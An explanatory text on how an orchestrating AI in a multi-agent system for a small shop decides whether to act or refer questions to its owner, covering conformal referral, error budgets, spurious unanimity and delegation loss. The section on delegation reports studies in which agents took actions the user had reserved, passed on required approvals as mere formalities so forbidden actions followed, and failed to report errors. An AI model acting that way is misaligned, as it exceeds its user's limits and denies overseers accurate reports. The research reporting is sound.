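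The range narrows if the owner makes mistakes, and runs from 0.46 to 0.92 if she is right 90 per cent of the time. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest learning a person's reliability from past outcomes, as with any other source of evidence, and giving a human opinion less weight when it is likely to be correlated with the agents'. For example, an owner who has only read the orchestrator's summary adds little independent evidence.

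Referring a question to the principal is one of several ways to get an answer. In Papamarkou and colleagues' example of a system failure, the orchestrator can question another agent, run a diagnostic tool or call a human operator. Each option must be worth the time and resources it takes. In the shop, a ten-minute test of the order page is better than asking the owner to guess whether the page is secure. It is most useful to ask her about things only she knows, such as whether she can accept a week's delay.

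### Conformal Social Choice

The calculation so far needs probabilities that the orchestrator can trust. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, offer a method that works even if the agents' stated probabilities are badly calibrated. Their Conformal Social Choice keeps a set of plausible answers and refers the question if more than one remains. Suppose the shop's checkout has failed and the agents are considering four possible causes:

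1. Each agent gives a probability for every cause after a debate with a fixed number of rounds, and the orchestrator averages them.
2. The orchestrator has already done the same for 99 past failures with known causes. For each, it calculated a score of 1 minus the pooled probability of the true cause, so a high score means that the agents did badly.
3. To include the true cause at least 95 per cent of the time, it takes the 95th smallest of these scores. Suppose this is 0.85.
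4. For the new failure, it keeps every cause with a pooled probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.
5. If one cause remains, it acts on it. If several remain, it refers the choice to a person and lists them. If none remains, it asks for a full review.

If the pooled probabilities are 0.88, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, the orchestrator acts on the first cause. If they are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, it refers the first two causes to the principal. The set can be empty only if the cut-off is higher, for example if it is 0.6 and no cause reaches it.

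The guarantee requires the new failure to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that any order of the 100 cases was equally likely. The new failure's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true cause. Exchangeability fails if the kinds of failure change, for example because the shop has moved to a new payment provider. The guarantee also requires the debate round to be chosen in advance, so it does not hold if the system stops at the first round that leaves a single answer.

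The 95 per cent guarantee covers all questions together, not just those on which the system acts alone. If the system acted alone on only 6 per cent of questions, most of those answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on 4,158 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. After four rounds of debate, all three models agreed on a wrong answer 586 times. The method would have referred 81.9 per cent of these cases, along with 31.9 per cent of the 3,434 cases where they all agreed on the right answer. Fewer than a third of these referrals would therefore have caught an error. If the person always answered correctly, the referrals would be worthwhile when a wrong answer costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a referral.

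The average combines very different results across subjects. In law, the method would have referred 97.5 per cent of the wrong agreements but also 95.9 per cent of the right ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. In mathematics, it would have referred only 11.4 per cent of the wrong agreements. The models were already right on about 95 per cent of the mathematics questions, so the method could meet its target without referring most of their mistakes.

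A much simpler rule did about as well. It refers a question unless the top answer has a pooled probability of at least 0.95, and it caught 79.4 per cent of the wrong agreements while referring 26.8 per cent of the right ones. The conformal method caught more, but made about 13 more referrals for each extra wrong agreement it caught. Unlike the simpler rule, it provides the guarantee and a list of plausible answers. The list helps with a question such as what caused a failure, but for a yes-or-no question such as whether to release an update, it shows the owner only that the orchestrator is unsure. The guarantee also treats all errors alike, so the orchestrator still has to account for a leak being worse than a delay.

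#### Setting an error budget

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes a system that lets the user limit how often it acts wrongly. The system finds past debates in which the leading answer had a similar probability and a similar lead. It takes the share of those debates that ended in a right answer, subtracts allowances for the limited number of cases and for their imperfect similarity to the current debate, and acts only if the result is high enough.

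On the four larger benchmarks, the system acted on 28 to 84 per cent of questions and was right on 89 to 97 per cent of those. It used only about a tenth of its error budget, but the researchers had chosen the budgets so that it would use about that much. The budgets allowed wrong actions on 22 to 38 per cent of all questions. Simple confidence thresholds, tuned to act on the same share of questions, were about as accurate.

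The method also needs more past cases than a small shop has. With the researchers' settings, even 512 identical cases, all decided correctly, would support a reliability of only 0.92. That meets an owner's threshold of 0.8 but not 0.95.

### What to show the principal

Knowing what the agents disagree about helps the owner decide more than knowing that "two of three agents recommend release." For example, a message might explain that the agents agree the update does what she asked but disagree about whether customers can open one another's orders. The security agent opened another customer's order on a test copy of the site. The general review agent believes the live site would block the attempt, but nobody has checked. The message should also explain what harm waiting could do and what will happen if she doesn't reply.

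When the orchestrator names the disputed premise, the principal can settle the dispute or send someone to check the premise. Seeing the evidence helps her judge how seriously to take each side. The orchestrator should quote the dissenting agent where it can, to preserve the details.

It is less clear whether a decision maker should see the specialists' recommendations as well as their findings. When Sheshanarayana and Magar removed the recommendations from the reports, needless escalation by Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 23.7 to 15.5 per cent, but escalation by Llama 3.1 8B rose. A person may react differently from either model. Putting the evidence first at least lets the owner form her own view before she reads the advice.

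Dissent is worth recording even when it doesn't justify a referral. If one of the three reviewers in the earlier example objects, the update is still 92 per cent likely to be sound, and an owner with a threshold of 0.8 should usually release it. The orchestrator can release the update and list the objection in a weekly report. If the objection turns out to be right, the owner can then see which agent noticed the flaw.

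### The cost of asking too often

Each referral leaves the owner with less attention for the next. Suppose, in the example with three reviewers, that a missed flaw costs 20, a wrongful refusal 1 and a referral 0.2. If the owner always decides correctly, the best policy is to release updates with no objections, refer those with one or two and hold back those with three. This policy costs an average of 0.12 per update, compared with 0.30 for the single veto.

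Under this policy, however, she receives 31 referrals for every 100 updates, and only about one in five involves a real flaw. If she gets used to false alarms and approves everything without reading it, the average cost rises to 1.38, more than four times the veto's. A referral rule that assumes a careful owner can therefore be much worse than no referrals.

The orchestrator can make fewer referrals to the principal by testing objections before passing them on and by grouping questions that can wait. It can also ask her once for a standing rule, such as "release changes to product descriptions unless an agent finds a security hole", instead of asking about every update. If she approves 50 referrals in a row, each within a few seconds, the orchestrator should stop treating her approval as a careful check.

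## Disagreement about what the principal wants

The approval threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm the owner. The previous section assumed those harms were known, but specialists often make their own assumptions about them. Suppose the owner asks the orchestrator to "make the order system better", and her developer proposes rewriting it. One agent takes "better" to mean cheaper to run, and another, less likely to crash. They could agree on every fact about the rewrite and still give opposite advice.

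Sometimes an agent has misread the instruction, and a clearer one would fix the error. In other cases, its developers have given it a partial target, such as speed, safety or cost. A cost agent may recommend the cheapest option even when it has been told that the owner also worries about crashes. A clearer instruction from her won't change that, so the orchestrator has to allow for what the agent leaves out.

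### Facts, wishes and recommendations

| Kind of statement | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment about the world | "The rewrite has a 90 per cent chance of cutting the hosting bill" | Tests, records and later results |
| Judgment about the owner's wishes | "She would pay more for fewer crashes" | Her instructions and past choices, or a question to her |
| Recommendation | "Do the rewrite" | Separate the facts from the wishes and check each |

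A recommendation combines a prediction about outcomes with a judgment of how much those outcomes matter. If the cost agent returns only "do the rewrite", the orchestrator can't tell whether the agent predicts that savings are likely or just gives them a lot of weight.

When agents vote on recommendations, the weight of each goal also depends on how many agents pursue it. Suppose a change would save £300 but add £500 to the expected losses from crashes. A hosting agent and a staffing agent, which both aim to cut costs, vote for the change, and a reliability agent votes against it. The change passes and leaves the owner £200 worse off on average. If her developer had set up two reliability agents and one cost agent, the same change would have failed.

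### Unanimous approval for conflicting reasons

Even a unanimous recommendation can be wrong for the owner. Suppose the rewrite costs £1,050 and could have two benefits, a lower hosting bill and fewer crashes. The owner values each benefit at £1,000. The cost agent values only the lower bill and the reliability agent values only the fewer crashes, each at £2,000.

| | Chance of lower bill | Chance of fewer crashes | Value of lower bill | Value of fewer crashes | Expected benefit |
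|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost agent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Reliability agent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Owner's values, averaged beliefs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Both agents approve the rewrite because 1.8 is more than 1.05. But the owner should refuse it, because it is worth only 1.0 to her whether she averages the agents' beliefs or adopts either agent's beliefs in full (0.9 + 0.1). Each agent approves only because it counts the benefit it expects at twice the owner's value and ignores the other benefit.

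Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement of this kind, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He criticises the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end an old way of life that they dislike. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason either to build the bridge or not to build it, because a preference alone isn't a reason and the reasons behind these preferences conflict.

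Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two men who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, and they can't both be right about that. The paper also includes a case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that is closer to the shop's. Several experts supply both probabilities and values, and all of them prefer option a, but their average probabilities and average values favour option b. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

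The verdict on the rewrite reverses if each agent is the real expert on its own benefit. The orchestrator should then use the cost agent's 0.9 for the bill and the reliability agent's 0.9 for the crashes. The expected benefit to the owner is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and she should approve. If the orchestrator instead averages the two beliefs about each benefit, it should approve once each agent's weight on its own subject exceeds about 0.53, so even a small difference in expertise is enough. Each agent makes the same recommendation in either case, so the orchestrator can't tell from the recommendations which case it faces.

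In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose that agreement should count only if a single belief could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails this test because no belief gives both men a better than five in six chance of winning. The rewrite passes because someone who gave both benefits a probability of 0.9 would approve it with either agent's values. But passing shows only that such a belief is possible, so the orchestrator still has to find out whether it is true.

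### Combining beliefs and values

It might seem natural for a group to combine its members' beliefs, combine their values separately, and then choose the option with the highest expected value. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that meet four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
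- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option when all its members prefer another.

They proved that such a procedure must always take its beliefs from one member.

The rewrite shows how the conditions conflict. Averaging the two agents' values gives 1 for each benefit, which happens to match the owner's values. If the procedure also averages their beliefs, it rejects a rewrite that both agents want. Using the cost agent's beliefs alone doesn't change this result, because the expected benefit is still 1.0. To accept the rewrite, the procedure would also have to give more weight to that agent's values.

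Mongin explains that the proof of such impossibility theorems applies the Pareto principle to both genuine and spurious unanimity. The proof fails without the spurious cases. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also traces similar results to spurious unanimity, in a setting where people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the principle so that the group must follow its members' shared ranking of two options only if the members agree on how likely each outcome is. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of its members' values.

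This solution doesn't suit specialists with different expertise, because each agent's weight must be the same for every question. Whatever weights the cost and reliability agents get, the averaged probabilities of the two benefits add up to 1, so the orchestrator refuses the rewrite even if each agent is the expert on its own benefit.

Agreement about probabilities can also mislead when agents have different evidence. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and an observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 0.1, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 0.1, both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem,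 known as "complementary ignorance", as an objection to the restricted principle.

The impossibility theorem matters less to the shop's owner than to a group of equals, because she has no reason to accept its fourth condition. Nehring illustrates the difference with an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen. One person gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each therefore sees a 9 per cent chance of success, which is just too low to justify investing. Averaging their probabilities for each event gives 0.5 for both, so the chance of success becomes 25 per cent, which favours investing.

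If the two are partners risking their own money, Nehring thinks there is a strong case for respecting their shared refusal. If they are trustees for a child, their preferences don't count in themselves, and only their information matters. Specialists that serve one principal are in the trustees' position, so the orchestrator can combine their beliefs, use only the principal's values, and overrule a unanimous recommendation when the combined beliefs and those values favor a different choice.

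### The French Assembly's two questions

The French Constituent Assembly's debate of 1789, mentioned earlier, shows how a vote on recommendations can hide the answer to a factual question. List, following Elster, describes three groups of roughly equal size:

| | Is a stable regime desirable? | Would two chambers make it stable? | Should there be two chambers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactionaries | No | Yes | No |
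| Moderates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radicals | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The first question is about values and the second is about facts. Members of an assembly may vote on both, because they represent people with different aims. If the same three groups were instead advising a single ruler who wanted stability, she would already have answered the first question and would need their advice only on the second. If she trusted the groups equally, she should create two chambers, although two of the three advised against it.

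Anyone who knew the reactionaries' aims could have treated their opposition to two chambers as evidence that two chambers would bring stability. Given that evidence, a ruler who wanted stability should have favored two chambers, while one who wanted the regime to fall should have opposed them.

### Applying the owner's values once

The remedy is to keep the two kinds of question apart until the end. For the rewrite, the orchestrator would proceed like this:

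1. It writes down the owner's goals and how she trades them off against each other, in her own words where possible.
2. It lists the facts that matter to those goals, such as the change in the hosting bill and the number of hours the shop would be offline.
3. It asks the specialists for probabilities and amounts, but not yet for recommendations.
4. It combines their answers on each fact, giving more weight to agents with better records on that subject.
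5. It applies the owner's values to the results and compares the options.

The principal's values should enter only in the last step, because otherwise the system may count them twice. Suppose a crash in December would cost her £10,000, has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and could be prevented for £1,500. The expected loss is £1,000, so prevention isn't worth the money. If the reliability agent reports 20 per cent "to be safe", the expected loss appears to be £2,000, and the orchestrator pays for the protection. This counts the harm of a crash twice, once in the £10,000 and again in the inflated probability.

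Once the orchestrator has the facts, it can still use the agents' recommendations as a check. If the cost agent opposes the rewrite even though its own figures and the owner's stated values support it, the orchestrator should ask why. The agent may have noticed something she cares about that isn't on the list. It may also have an incentive to slant its advice, as discussed earlier.

### When facts and values mix

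One objection to this procedure is that values already shape what experts report as fact. *Economics as a moral science* (2013) argues that basic economic concepts such as Pareto efficiency contain values that economists don't always acknowledge. The shop's premise q, "the update opens no *serious* security hole", has the same problem, because an agent that calls a hole serious has judged how much harm is too much. The orchestrator can reduce the problem by asking what an attacker could see, how many customers an attack would affect and how likely one is, then using the owner's values to decide what counts as serious.

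Values also influence which facts an agent looks for. A cost agent may never check whether a cheaper host would annoy customers, so its report could be accurate but incomplete. To prevent this, the orchestrator should base its questions on the owner's goals rather than on what the agents report.

It may also be impossible to work out an agent's beliefs from its recommendations. An agent that would spend up to £2,000 to prevent a crash might expect a 20 per cent chance of losing £10,000 or a 10 per cent chance of losing £20,000. According to *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, if the value of an outcome can depend on the circumstances, a person's preferences leave both their probabilities and their values extremely uncertain. Asking the agent for the probability and the size of the loss separately removes the need to infer them.

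Some facts depend on what the owner chooses. The number of customers who leave after a crash may depend on whether she offers refunds, so an agent can't forecast it without assuming what she wants. The agent should give one forecast with refunds and one without, and leave the choice to her.

### What delegation does to a request

A more serious objection is that the orchestrator itself may misunderstand the owner. If the owner's values enter the decision only through the orchestrator, one misreading affects the whole decision. Recent experiments show that language models alter requests when they pass them on.

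In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested four models on simple factual questions, such as when certain books came out. They compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator that passed each question to another agent running on the same model. For facts from before the models' training ended, both arrangements answered 77 per cent correctly on average. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75 per cent and the delegating system scored 66 per cent.

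Part of the problem was that orchestrators added wrong guesses to the questions they delegated. When asked about the 2026 book *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told the other agent to find the release date of a song with the same title. The agent correctly answered 2015, which was useless to the user. When GPT-5 delegated questions about new books and specified what kind of work each one was, it was right only 4 to 6 per cent of the time. Other failures also lowered the scores, such as agents sometimes not telling the orchestrator that they had been unable to open a page.

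Agents can also overstep limits the user has set. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions. For example, agents might be asked to prepare a batch of payments but not issue any. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7 per cent. The rate was 11.7 per cent in systems where supervisors delegated to workers, although these systems also completed more of the required work. It rose from 2.7 per cent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 per cent with three. The deeper systems also had more handoffs and more chances to use tools, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

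*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple model in which every handoff loses the same share of the user's intent. If that share is 3 per cent, a chain of five agents loses about 14 per cent and a chain of ten loses 26. These figures are illustrative. Xu and colleagues found instead that, in systems with supervisors, more than 70 per cent of the losses happened at the first handoff, even when there were three levels. If three handoffs were equally risky, the first would account for only about a third. An owner should therefore check the orchestrator's first restatement of her request most carefully.

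An agent can also pass on a condition in a weakened form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a reviewer found that an action needed an approval nobody had given, and another agent then wrote the handoff. Some handoffs mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. In one test with 64 weakened handoffs, the receiving agents chose a forbidden action 85 per cent of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored the full condition, including who could give approval and what to do until then. The 85 per cent figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary use, because the agents had been told not to treat mere caveats as obstacles.

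Both studies suggest keeping the user's original words available. Xu and colleagues had a separate component turn the original request into a rule for each tool and check every action against those rules. This reduced unauthorised actions in every combination of models they tested, and lowered the share of completed tasks by only 1.6 percentage points overall. When agents passed the rules down the chain instead, each one could tighten them, and the system blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the actions the task required. The orchestrator should give each specialist the owner's exact request along with the question that specialist must answer.

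### Treating her wishes as uncertain

Keeping the owner's words can still leave doubt about what she meant. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator assign probabilities to her possible values, as it would to unknown facts, and account for both kinds of uncertainty when it chooses.

In the rewrite example with averaged beliefs, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the principal values fewer crashes at 1 and a 30 per cent chance that she values them at 1.5. The rewrite then has a net value of −0.05 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, or 0.025 on average, so the orchestrator should approve it if it can't ask her. If it can ask, it will approve only in the second case, for an average gain of 0.06. Her answer is therefore worth 0.035, or £35. If both agents are experts on their own benefits, she should approve in either case, so the orchestrator doesn't need to ask.

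The owner's stated wishes should normally outweigh the agents' guesses about what she wants. Three agents built on the same model may all assume that a small shop wants to save money, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than one message in which she asks for fewer crashes.

The principal's latest statement should also replace earlier ones that it contradicts, but agents don't always do this. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested agents in conversations where users added, withdrew or replaced parts of a request. The agents scored 0.469 in these conversations and 0.734 in conversations of the same length without changes. The paper's proposed remedy is to keep a record of the user's current wishes and delete withdrawn ones, along with any conclusions drawn from them. If the shop's owner drops her demand for a lower hosting bill, the orchestrator must also drop the cheaper host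 it chose because of that demand.

An owner may not be able to state her trade-offs in numbers, but she can say which outcomes she would accept. Kovalerchuk and Fegley, in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, describe a way to learn a person's unwritten decision rule from a few such answers. Three yes-or-no features of the rewrite, such as a lower bill, fewer crashes and completion before Christmas, can combine in eight ways. If the owner would accept a rewrite that only reduces crashes, she should also accept one that reduces crashes and has one or both of the other features. That one answer settles four of the eight combinations. This works only if adding a feature never makes the outcome worse for her. If finishing before Christmas meant switching systems during her busiest week, the orchestrator would have to ask about that separately.
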